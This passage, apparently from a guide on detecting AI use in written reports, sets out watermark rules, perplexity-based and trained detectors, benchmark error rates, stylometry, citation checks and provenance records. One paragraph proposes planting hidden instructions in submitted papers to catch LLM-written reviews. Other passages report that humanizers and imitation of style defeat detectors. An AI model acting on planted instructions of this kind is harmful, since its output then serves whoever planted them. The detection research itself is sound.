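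The code commits providers to offering detection systems, but Nemecek and colleagues note that it doesn't establish independent audits or a shared detector. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said watermarking harms quality only in very short texts and that the drafters had set the threshold at 200 tokens, about 150 words. Many individual findings in an audit or hazard report are shorter than that.

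California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to mark images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool, but it doesn't cover text, so it doesn't help with written reports.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, cover text. They require visible labels in many cases and hidden labels in a file's metadata. They encourage digital watermarks but don't require them. Visible labels are easy to delete, and the metadata is lost when someone copies a paragraph into another document. A provider may also leave out the visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling the text, but the provider must then keep a log for at least six months. That log could be more useful to an investigator than the label, if the provider is willing or obliged to hand it over.

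### What a positive result means

If a detector with a known false positive rate finds a company's watermark in a long passage, an investigator can say that the company's AI probably chose many of the words, but not that it formed the assessment. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press release that a person drafts and Claude then tidies up, translates or formats.

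Translation is the clearest example. If the refrigeration engineer writes her whole report in Polish and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every English word, so the report can carry a strong mark even though every hazard and rating is hers. If she instead asks Claude for the fourteen ratings and types them into her own table, Claude has made the judgments, but the report carries almost no mark. The strength of a watermark depends on how many words the model chose, and the most important words in a hazard report may be a few ratings such as "unlikely" and "severe".

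The watermark also remains in copied text. If a manufacturer used Claude to write a description of a valve and the engineer quotes it, the detector may flag that paragraph. An investigator should test each section separately if it is long enough, and check whether the flagged sections were copied from another source.

As with a planted phrase, a positive result is most useful when it contradicts a declaration, such as the engineer's statement that she used no AI.

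### What a negative result means

A negative result means only that the detector did not find one company's mark. According to OpenAI's figures, its detector misses about 20% of marked texts when they are unedited 200-token passages on psychology, so a negative result is reasonable evidence that such a text did not come straight from a marked OpenAI model. Once a quarter of the words have been changed, 83% of marked texts and 99% of unmarked texts test negative, so a negative result barely helps to distinguish them.

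Even a perfect detector for Claude's watermark would miss ChatGPT text from outside the EU, text from an open-weight model on the engineer's laptop, and any text written before the model's provider began watermarking. An investigator who gets a negative result should therefore write "We did not find Claude's watermark in sections 2 to 6" and not claim that a person wrote them.

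## AI-text detectors and stylometry

AI-text detectors and stylometry need only the text of the report, so the owner of the ammonia plant can still use them if nobody planted a phrase in the plant drawings and no AI company will run its watermark detector. These methods use habits of wording to distinguish AI text from human text, or one writer's text from another's. The habits overlap, so any such method can flag an honest writer. How often this happens depends on the detector, the AI model and what the rules count as AI use.

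### Probability methods

LLMs tend to write tokens that LLMs consider likely, so a very predictable text may have come from one. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. A detector runs the text through a language model, notes the probability p that the model gives to each of the T tokens, and calculates

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

If four tokens each have a probability of 0.5, their product is 0.0625 and the perplexity is 2, as if the model had chosen between two equally likely tokens each time. If a person picks less predictable tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01, the product is 0.0001 and the perplexity is 10.

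Perplexity alone is a poor test because it also depends on the subject. An engineer's safety warnings consist largely of stock phrases and have low perplexity, while an AI's poem about a compressor might have high perplexity. Fast-DetectGPT corrects for this by comparing the text with alternative wordings that a model could have chosen at the same points:

score = (log-probability of the text − mean log-probability of the alternatives) ÷ standard deviation of the alternatives

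Suppose a 200-token passage has a log-probability of −400, and the alternatives average −475 with a standard deviation of 25. The score is 75 ÷ 25 = 3, so the passage's words are likelier overall than the alternatives, as they tend to be in chatbot text. A person's passage with the same alternatives might have a log-probability of −465 and score 0.4.

Binoculars uses two similar language models. It measures the text's perplexity under the first model, then a second perplexity based on how unlikely the second model's predictions for the same text are under the first. The score is the log of the first perplexity divided by the log of the second, and a low score suggests AI. An unusual subject raises both perplexities, so it affects the score less than it affects perplexity alone. For example, log perplexities of 2.0 and 2.5 give a score of 0.8, while a person's text might have 3.0 and 2.8,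 for a score of 1.07.

All these methods need a stand-in model, because outsiders can't see the probabilities that ChatGPT or Claude assigns to words. The stand-in is often a small open model such as Falcon-7B. The score is less reliable when a new chatbot's writing differs more from the stand-in's.

### Trained classifiers

Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero learn from examples to distinguish AI text from human text. Pangram's developers take human texts, have LLMs write closely matching ones, and train a neural network to tell them apart. Without the matching, the network might rely on differences in subject between the human and AI texts. The developers also look for texts that the network misclassifies and train it further on those. GPTZero publishes less about its methods. Both detectors label texts as AI, human or something in between, which GPTZero calls "mixed".

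A detector's false positive rate can depend heavily on how an investigator treats "mixed" labels and less confident results. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors, including GPTZero, on essays from before ChatGPT, and both rarely labelled them as AI. But when the researchers also counted "mixed" as AI and accepted less confident results, GPTZero's false positive rate rose roughly tenfold.

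Some models estimate how heavily an AI edited a text. To train one called EditLens, researchers had LLMs edit human texts and measured how much each edited version differed from the original. EditLens learned to predict this difference from the edited text alone, since a checker rarely has the original. Pangram has used this approach since version 3.0, and it labels a text AI-assisted only when the estimated amount of editing passes a threshold. By contrast, *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) counts any text that has passed through an LLM as AI prose, including a set in which the median edit changed 2% of the words. The same detector can therefore have very different error rates in two sound evaluations.

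### Comparison with AI reviews of the same paper

A conference that suspects a review has something most investigators lack, the paper that the reviewer was supposed to assess. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, used it in a method they call Anchor:

1. An LLM writes its own review of the paper.
2. Software turns both reviews into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
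3. If the two lists are more similar than a threshold, the method flags the suspected review.

The checker doesn't know which LLM a reviewer might have used, so Anchor has several LLMs write reviews and flags a submitted review that closely matches any of them. With thresholds set to flag 0.1% of human reviews, Anchor caught 63.5% of reviews by GPT-4o, compared with 17.1% for Binoculars. The two methods performed about equally on reviews by Gemini 1.5 Pro.

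Anchor seems to respond to a review's arguments more than to its style. When Yu and colleagues reduced human reviews to bullet points and had GPT-4.1 write them up again, Anchor flagged only 5.8% of the results at the same threshold. That would help a conference that cares who formed the assessment. But a competent reviewer also makes the obvious points. Any good report on an ammonia plant will mention leaking valves, so a close match with an AI's list of hazards is weak evidence that the engineer copied it.

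### How detectors handle polished reviews

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, by Saha, Juneja and colleagues, tests whether detectors can tell polishing from heavier AI help. The researchers started with 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, long before ChatGPT, and had LLMs produce new versions with different amounts of human input:

- **Basic prompt:** the LLM received the paper and the conference's reviewing guidelines.
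- **Elaborate prompt:** it also received general advice on how to write a good review.
- **Human key points:** it received the paper and the main points of a real review, and expanded them to about four times their length.
- **Polished:** it received only a human review and improved the grammar, flow and clarity.

The dataset contains 50,156 reviews, including some reworded versions. In the first two groups the AI judged, in the third it drafted, and only the fourth complies with a polishing-only policy. The table shows the share of each group that five detectors flagged as AI. It uses the harder part of the dataset, which has newer models and more varied prompts. The researchers counted "mixed" results from Pangram and GPTZero as human, which gives reviewers the benefit of the doubt.

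| Detector | Basic prompt | Elaborate prompt | Human key points | Polished | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.0 | 97.0% | 99.3% | 92.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPTZero | 96.0% | 95.8% | 89.4% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1% | 68.2% | 63.1% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Log-likelihood (similar to perplexity) | 46.0% | 40.9% | 30.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Binoculars | 21.6% | 22.3% | 14.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

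Across the first two groups combined, Pangram caught 98.3% of the AI-written reviews and GPTZero caught 95.8%. The open detectors did much worse. Fast-DetectGPT caught every basic-prompt review in the easier part of the dataset, which came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, but only 72.1% of those in the harder part. Giving it the paper under review as context raised that rate to 75.3%, but also increased the share of polished reviews it flagged from 4.6% to 9.5%.

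The false positive rate on polished reviews depended on which LLM did the polishing. Pangram flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished by Qwen-3, a Chinese open model. The prompt also mattered. If a reviewer attached the paper or didn't tell the LLM to preserve the content, the LLM sometimes added points the reviewer hadn't made. Pangram labelled about 20% of the reviews from such prompts as AI, although the reviewers might have considered this polishing.

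Rewording fully AI-written reviews with a commercial "humanizer" cut the share that Pangram labelled AI from 100% to 44.6%. The open detectors no longer caught any of them.

Saha and colleagues also tried comparing each review with 45 AI reviews of the same paper. A classifier trained on these similarities detected up to 98.8% of reviews generated with a basic prompt, but it wrongly flagged 2% to 4% of human reviews and at least 4% of polished ones. These results are less encouraging than the Anchor results.

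#### Classifiers based on style

The researchers then trained a classifier on 38 measures of style, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and share of adjectives. It detected 99.1% of basic-prompt reviews when its training data included other reviews by the same LLMs. When they left Llama 3.1 out of the training data, it detected only 45.3% of that model's reviews. When they left out Qwen-3, it wrongly flagged 11.0% of the reviews that Qwen-3 had polished. A neural network trained on the full text wrongly flagged 11.5% of them.

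Near-perfect scores on a researcher's own dataset are therefore weak evidence that a detector will work elsewhere. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Are we still able to recognize pearls?*, had an LLM score reviews on eight markers, such as the absence of a personal voice, and reached 99.6% accuracy. Half of their AI reviews came from prompts designed to hide those markers, which makes the result more impressive. But all their human reviews date from 2016 and 2017, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise old reviews. Shen and Wang's classifier correctly sorted all 320 ICLR reviews from its training year, but they warn that it may not generalise to ChatGPT or Gemini because one DeepSeek model wrote all their AI examples.

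### Whether conferences can enforce polishing-only policies

Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences currently can't enforce policies that let reviewers use LLMs only for polishing. NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews, so a false positive rate of 3% would produce at least 2,250 wrongful accusations if every review had been polished with an LLM. If 40% had been, the 3.1% false positive rate of the detector Pangram would still produce about 930.

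They are right that a conference shouldn't punish reviewers based on a detector's label alone. Their broader claim, that nobody can enforce such a policy, is less convincing because detectors aren't the only way to enforce one. Their rate applies to texts of about 350 words, so it doesn't carry over to whole papers, such as those NeurIPS rejected from its position-paper track.

A conference could let reviewers polish their reviews with AI but forbid them from uploading the paper to it, and then plant hidden instructions in the paper. A review that followed those instructions would be strong evidence of a violation, since polishing a review doesn't require the paper. A detector could also select reviews for a person to examine, as ICLR's software did.

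Permitting only certain tools might also help. When Saha and colleagues accepted all of Grammarly's suggestions for 100 human-written reviews, Pangram labelled 89 as human, 11 as mixed and none as AI. They infer that conferences could enforce a policy that permits this kind of editing. But with only 100 reviews, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 3%, which is about the rate they consider unacceptable for LLMs.

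Newer detectors try to separate the source of a text's ideas from the source of its wording. Policies that allow AI only for polishing need this distinction. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to reduce each document to an outline of its claims and events. It then paraphrases the outlines to remove the original wording and trains a classifier on them, so the classifier has to learn mostly from what the documents say. When LLMs wrote documents from full human outlines, IdeaLens flagged 6.8% of them and Pangram 4 flagged 92.4%.

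This isn't yet accurate enough to solve the problem. Across ten benchmarks in which an AI polished, paraphrased or rewrote human text, IdeaLens flagged 5.6% of the texts on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with Saha and colleagues' 3%, because some of the rewriting was heavier than the polishing they tested.

A total ban avoids the need to separate polishing from drafting, but it is hard to enforce against polishing. Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews as human, so it would miss most of them. GPTZero labelled only 10.5% as human and most of the rest as mixed. GPTZero would therefore be more useful than Pangram for finding polished text under a total ban, provided the conference accepted its higher false positive rate on human reviews.

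### Why the 18-detector benchmark looks worse

Yu and colleagues tested 18 detectors on 287,052 reviews and found most of them nearly useless as evidence for an accusation. With thresholds set to flag 1% of human-written reviews, Binoculars caught 45.2% of reviews by GPT-4o, 77.0% by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 85.5% by Gemini 1.5 Pro. None of the other 17 detectors reached 20% on any of these models.

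The main reason is that all 18 detectors were open, so the benchmark doesn't include Pangram or GPTZero. The test was also strict, because Yu and colleagues set each threshold on ICLR reviews, applied it to NeurIPS reviews as well, and concentrated on false positive rates of 1% or less.

A detector can score well on AUROC, a common measure of accuracy, and still miss most AI text when false positives must be rare. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random AI text a more AI-like score than a random human text. Binoculars had an AUROC of about 0.96 on GPT-4o reviews, but it caught only 17.1% of them when the threshold allowed one false positive in a thousand. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including ones that nobody would use to accuse a person, so an investigator also needs to know the detection rate at a low false positive rate.

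The two studies also rank the open detectors differently. Yu and colleagues found that Binoculars performed best, with Fast-DetectGPT far behind, whereas Saha and colleagues found the reverse. The studies used different LLMs and prompts and set their thresholds differently. Saha and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged none of the human reviews in a calibration set, so a single unusual review could determine how strict a detector became. Readers can therefore infer little about an open detector's error rate from its name unless they also know its settings.

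In both studies, light editing was hard to detect. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o edit human reviews at four levels, from minimum to maximum. At the 0.1% threshold, Binoculars and Anchor flagged at most 2.5% of reviews at the three lower levels. At the maximum level, Anchor flagged 60.8% and Binoculars 9.2%.

### Tests on the newest models

Current commercial detectors do very well on text that an AI wrote from scratch. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 texts by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and neither made a mistake. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 control web pages from before AI text was common, and the detector flagged two. It caught only about 71% of AI texts in languages other than English.

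Detection can fail suddenly when a new model is released. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to write versions of 100 human abstracts from 2010. Shortly after the model's release in March 2026, the detector Pangram 3.2 classed 66% of the AI-written abstracts as fully human. An updated version of Pangram did much better in May.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested whether detectors trained on text from earlier models still work on later models from the same company. The study used 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. Each version reduced about 4,000 human-written abstracts to key points, then wrote new abstracts from those points. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors and set them to flag 1% of human abstracts. The detectors usually caught more than 85%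 of the abstracts written by later versions, but they caught only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. These two models' vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors.

Training on every version didn't fully solve the problem. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, one for each version, at least one of them flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's abstracts.

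They also tested Pangram 3.3.2, which flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. It missed 45.2% of rewrites in the health sciences but 26.5% in the social sciences, so someone checking medical papers can't rely on an average across fields. Pangram retired this version on 30 September 2026, and its successors may do better.

These results are compatible with the perfect scores in *Synthetic Sources?*, where the AI was given only the first four words of a human text. In the rewriting tests, a person supplied the content, which makes the output harder to tell from human writing. When an engineer has an AI write up her site notes, the task is closer to the rewriting tests.

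#### Asking a chatbot

In May 2026 the literary magazine *Granta* asked Claude whether an AI had written a prize-winning story, and many people mocked the magazine for it. According to Desai and colleagues, asking an LLM became a workable method within a few months. They gave LLMs a single document and a simple prompt asking where its wording and ideas came from. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. Out of 9,687 human documents, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. A Pangram Labs employee co-wrote the study, but the result hardly favours the company, since an LLM matched its product's detection rate at a lower price.

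Accuracy varies widely between LLMs. GPT-4o correctly identified the source of both the wording and the ideas (human or AI) in 27% of 860 documents, against 91% for Claude Fable 5.2. An LLM also gives reasons for its answer, which detectors rarely do, but plausible reasons can be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date earlier than the first LLMs as proof that a human wrote the text. When it did this for texts with human ideas in AI wording, its accuracy on the wording fell from 80.3% to 35.4%.

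LLMs can often tell which company's model wrote a text. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 35% of texts by models from eight other companies. Three of the LLMs attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Claude, possibly because Kimi's developer had trained it on Claude's output. LLMs almost never identified the exact version of a new model, with one correct answer in 1,792 texts, so this method can't replace a record of which version an engineer used.

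### Bias against people writing in a second language

The best-known objection to detectors comes from a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that seven detectors in the study wrongly labelled more than half of a set of English exam essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one detector flagged nearly 98% of the non-native speakers' essays.

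The likely cause was low perplexity, which means that a language model can easily predict the words in a text. People with a smaller vocabulary tend to use common words, which are easier to predict. When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the non-native essays, the detectors flagged fewer of them, even though AI had now edited them. The detectors also flagged more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified their vocabulary.

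More recent work is mixed. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers, so the explanation given for English doesn't hold for every language. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin reported a significant gap between native and non-native English writers only in texts of under 300 words. Turnitin has an interest in this result because it sells detection software to universities, and many hazard findings and reviewers' comments are shorter than 300 words. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) notes that Pangram 3.3 has a lower false positive rate on non-native English than earlier versions.

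Very low overall error rates also limit how large the bias can be. Pangram flagged none of the 9,687 human documents in the study by Desai and colleagues. If a tenth of those documents came from second-language writers, its false positive rate for that group would probably be below about 0.3%. The real share could be smaller, which would raise that limit. A higher score for one group may also have other causes, such as subject matter or the conventions of a discipline. *Style as a Confound* (2026) therefore compares original and language-edited versions of the same academic texts, which keeps the author and content constant.

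The larger risk now is probably for second-language writers who have an AI correct their English. Rajendhran and colleagues merged Pangram 4's three labels into two and found that it flagged 54.6% of a set of human essays with minor LLM corrections as AI. Saha and colleagues tested translation by using Google Translate and DeepL to convert English reviews into German, Chinese and Japanese and back. Pangram labelled at least 1% of the results fully AI in every test, and 4.5% in one. These flags don't show the older kind of bias, because an AI did affect the wording. But people who write in a second language have the most reason to use such tools, and many rules allow them to.

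Detectors may also mistake other groups' writing for AI text. There are anecdotes of this happening to autistic people, though far less evidence than for non-native English writers. *BAID* (2025) sets out to measure seven kinds of detector bias, including bias by age, dialect and political leaning.

### Comparing a text with the author's earlier writing

Stylometry can test whether the ammonia report resembles the engineer's earlier reports. The first step is to choose features that she is unlikely to control, such as sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of common words like "which" and "however". Common words are useful because they depend less on a report's subject than technical terms do.

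The checker then needs a measure of distance. A standard one, Burrows's Delta, expresses each feature in standard deviations from the average of a group of similar writers. It then averages the differences between the suspected text and the author's earlier writing. A real comparison would use a hundred or more common words, but the arithmetic is the same with these three features and invented numbers:

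| Feature | Average of similar writers (standard deviation) | Her earlier reports | Ammonia report | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 20 (4) | 16 | 24 | 2.0 |
| Semicolons per 1,000 words | 3 (2) | 1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| "However" per 1,000 words | 1 (0.5) | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The distance is (2.0 + 1.5 + 0.2) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.2. Whether that is large depends on how much her own reports vary. If they usually differ from each other by 0.5, the ammonia report is unusual for her. A colleague, a copy editor or the client's template could explain the difference just as well as an AI could, so the earlier reports should be of the same kind and for similar readers.

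The comparison also needs a lot of text. A word the writer uses once per hundred words should appear about 5 times in a 500-word section, but by chance the count could easily be anywhere from 1 to 9. In 10,000 words it should appear about 100 times, and the count would usually fall between 80 and 120. Combining many features helps, but a single section of a hazard report is still too short. Several thousand words on each side of the comparison would give a much firmer result.

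Stylometry becomes less reliable as people pick up habits from AI. If the engineer reads and edits chatbot text every day, her own sentences might grow from an average of 16 words to 20. Compared with her old reports, even a report she wrote alone would then look as though somebody else had helped. Using her recent reports instead risks missing AI use, because an AI may have drafted some of them and a new AI draft would match those. The safest comparison is with recent writing she produced under observation, but few employers have any.

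LLMs can now recognise some writers without being given samples of their writing. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, which had never been public. It relied on what it had learned about the reviewers' other writing, so it would rarely recognise an engineer who has published nothing. It was also more accurate on longer texts, identifying the writer for 13.8% of stories under 500 words and 43.3% of those over 4,000.

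If an LLM identifies the engineer from the text alone, that is some evidence that the wording is hers. Among public peer reviews that Pangram labelled AI, the LLMs tested identified the reviewer only 1% to 4% of the time. But style can be forged. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 imitate Reddit users. Among users it was very familiar with and could identify from real comments, it attributed at least one of its own imitations to the real person in 45% of cases. Using this method on peer reviews would also break the anonymity that a conference promises its reviewers.

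### When the words are human and the judgement is not

An engineer can easily avoid most of these methods by asking an AI for its assessment and then writing the report herself. Rajendhran and colleagues tested this situation with 50 stories that people wrote from outlines of AI-generated stories, without having seen the original text. Pangram flagged 8% of them and IdeaLens 68%. Desai and colleagues report that, on stories from the same dataset, Fable 5.2 recognised the AI's ideas 98% of the time, but Gemini 4 Argon only 30%.

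AI ideas can therefore leave traces even when the text is completely reworded, at least in fiction. IdeaLens checks for details that could apply to any similar subject, claims that go beyond the evidence, and omitted downsides. The stories it misclassified as human generally contained events or details that the writers had added. It also performs worse on short texts.

A hazard assessment contains much less textual evidence of AI use. The plant largely determines the list of hazards, so the engineer and the AI should agree on many of them. If she takes the AI's ratings and explains them in her own words, with valve numbers and observations from her site visit, the report will contain the specific details that point to a human author. The ratings come from a fixed scale, so a rating of "unlikely" reads the same whether she or the AI chose it.

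## Checking citations, drafts and system records

An engineer who rewords an AI's assessment removes most stylistic traces of it, but the content may still include mistakes typical of AI, and the work may have left behind drafts, files and logs. A checker can start with content errors and leftover chatbot phrases, because finding them only requires reading and searching the report. Getting records requires someone's cooperation, and questioning the author properly requires an expert's time.

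### Checking references

The best-known error is citing a source that doesn't exist. Such citations exposed both Deloitte reports and the prosecutor's reasons. A checker should confirm that each cited work exists, read it to see whether it supports the claim, and search it for any quoted words.

A reader can easily confirm by hand that a journal article exists. Retraction Watch describes a librarian who couldn't find some recent references, looked in the journal issues that should have contained them, and found different articles. A DOI, an article's permanent identifier, allows a similar check, because an invented one leads nowhere or to an unrelated paper.

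Software can do this for a whole reference list:

1. It extracts the list and splits each entry into authors, title, year and journal.
2. It looks for the title in scholarly databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex.
3. It compares the entry with the closest record it finds.
4. It flags the entry if the two don't match well enough.

A real reference can fail at any of these steps if, for example, the software misreads the PDF or the database doesn't include the work. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five such tools on 104 references that they had checked by hand.

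| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

At RefChecker's rates, a report with 60 references, two of them invented, would produce about 31 flags, 29 of them for real works. The test used only three documents, so the rates could be quite different for others. Even so, a flag means only that somebody should look the reference up.

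### Ordinary mistakes and invented sources

A correctly flagged reference isn't necessarily invented. Some of Badalova and Mayr's 33 problem references had wrong titles or faulty DOIs, which are mistakes people also make without AI. Maxim Topaz, a Columbia University researcher who led an audit of biomedical references, says in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026) that about a quarter of references in medical papers contain an error. In the traditional kind of error, the cited work exists but the page number is wrong or the finding is misreported. AI systems produce references that look correct in every detail, with well-known researchers as authors and a plausible date, but the cited works don't exist.

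A practical test for a faulty reference is whether correcting one or two details leads to a real work that the author could have meant. Some cases fall in between. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, counts as invented a reference with a real title and the correct venue but entirely wrong authors. Of the 464 suspicious references the study started with, conservative manual checks confirmed 30 as invented.

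Citations in safety reports are harder to check than those in research papers because they include withdrawn standards, manufacturers' manuals and internal reports, which scholarly databases often leave out. The quickest check is to ask the author for a copy of the cited document.

A reference's appearance in another paper's bibliography doesn't prove that the cited work exists, since invented references spread. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. Journals can be slow to remove invented references. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) concerns a pharmaceutical paper that cites a nonexistent *Nature* article attributed to one of the site's founders.

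### How many papers contain invented references

Topaz's audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, found 4,046 invented references. According to Badalova and Mayr's summary, one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026.

Zhao and colleagues get a much higher number. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from four large collections of papers. Some titles went unmatched even before LLMs, because of ordinary errors and gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the increase over that earlier rate. For instance, if 0.5% of references went unmatched before ChatGPT and 0.9% do now, about 0.4% are probably invented, though the method can't identify which ones. They estimate 146,932 invented references for 2025. In August 2025 the rate was 0.21% to 0.39% in three of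 the collections and 1.91% in SSRN, which holds working papers in social science and law.

The two studies give very different totals for PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz audited. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references there in August 2025 alone, twice what the audit found in over three years. Much of the gap probably comes from the audit's design. It checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed ID (the number of a paper in a medical database), so it missed invented references that had neither. It also confirmed cases individually, while the higher figure is a statistical excess that could include real works the databases hadn't yet added. So the audit's total is better read as a minimum.

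Peer review doesn't reliably catch these invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 of them in 53 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025, about 1% of the papers that the detection company GPTZero had scanned. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found nearly 300 papers with such references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Zhao and colleagues checked biology preprints that were later published in journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

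Invented references may already be becoming less common. In late November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". Any decline would appear late in published papers, because biomedical papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, according to Topaz. A clean reference list is already weak evidence that nobody used AI, since AI text was far more common in the cancer journals than invented references are in biomedical papers. It will become even weaker evidence if newer models do invent fewer sources.

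### What an invented reference shows about AI use

An invented reference is good evidence that something went wrong and fairly good evidence that AI was involved. Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in research fields where the estimated use of LLMs in writing was higher. However, some invented references may come from paper mills, which sell ready-made papers, or from authors who made them up themselves.

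An invented reference is much weaker evidence that AI did the thinking than that AI was used at all. In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain because most of its dozen or so references could not be found. The journal also objected to an AI-generated figure. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that the commentary's writers had given Copilot a list of PubMed IDs and asked it to format them as references. They may well have started from real papers, and Copilot's task was clerical. Topaz became interested in the subject after a chatbot polishing one of his own articles inserted an invented reference. He missed it when he checked the citations, but the journal's editor noticed it.

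The number of bad references is also weak evidence of how much of a paper an AI wrote. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the increase in unmatched references came from papers where they made up a small share of the list, so two in a list of 60 is typical and doesn't suggest that an AI wrote the whole paper.

An institution can often act without determining whether someone used AI. ICLR treats invented references as a violation of its ethics code, which bars authors from making false claims whether or not they used an LLM.

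References to real works that don't support the claim are harder to find than invented references. Zhao and colleagues consider them more common and say that reliable methods for detecting them are still being developed. A checker with limited time should first open the sources behind the ratings and safeguards. A mismatch there matters for safety, but it is weaker evidence of AI use than an invented reference, because people have always misreported sources.

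### Leftover chatbot phrases

Authors sometimes paste a chatbot's remarks to its user along with the text they wanted. Alex Glynn keeps a database, Academ-AI, of research papers that seem to contain undeclared AI text of this kind. The phrases include offers of more specific help, apologies for lacking access to patient data, and "Regenerate response", the label of a button in early versions of ChatGPT. Glynn analyzed the first 768 examples and found them in journals, conference proceedings and textbooks from highly respected publishers.

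When the collection held 500 papers, journals had changed or retracted only 15 of them (3%), and had altered five of those 15 without a formal notice. Of five formal corrections that left the paper in print, only one made it comply with the publisher's rule on declaring AI use.

Searching a report for such phrases takes seconds, and one like "as an AI language model" is close to conclusive unless the author is quoting a chatbot. But one careful proofreading removes them all, so the search catches only people who barely read what they pasted. A match also reveals little about how much the AI helped. In one case from the collection, the researchers explained that they had used ChatGPT to edit the English of a new passage and had overlooked the button label in their haste.

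A leftover chatbot phrase is most useful as a reason to look further. In one *PLOS ONE* paper, "regenerate response" appeared in the reference list, and a check of the whole list found that 18 of the 76 references probably didn't exist. Glynn points out that these references might never have been noticed if the authors had copied the text slightly more carefully.

### Records of how the work was made

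Provenance records can show who formed a judgement, but they disappear, so an investigator should ask everyone involved to preserve them before asking to see any.

| Record | What it can show | Who usually holds it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated notes and drafts | A judgement existed before any AI use | The author | Until the author discards them |
| Edit history | When each passage appeared, and often whether it arrived all at once | The author or employer, through the document service | Often lost when someone exports the text to a new file |
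| Prompts and outputs | What the person asked for and what the AI supplied | The author and the AI company | Until the user deletes them or the service's storage period ends |
| Analysis files | Whether the calculations give the reported numbers | The author or employer | As long as the project archive |
| Access logs of approved tools | Which work account used the tool and when, sometimes with the prompts | The employer | As long as the employer's settings allow |
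| Attribution lines in software | The contributor declared AI help | The software project | As long as the project's history |

If an edit history shows 900 words appearing in one step, the engineer may have pasted them from a chatbot, but she may equally have written them in another program. If the text grows sentence by sentence over two days, she probably composed it, although she could have retyped an AI's answer. A rating that changes in the same step as a large paste is more informative, because the pasted text may have changed her mind.

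Investigators can test a report's figures directly against its analysis files. If a report states that a leak would reach the loading bay in four minutes, an investigator can rerun the spreadsheet to see whether it gives that result. If no calculation exists, the investigator knows to ask about that figure.

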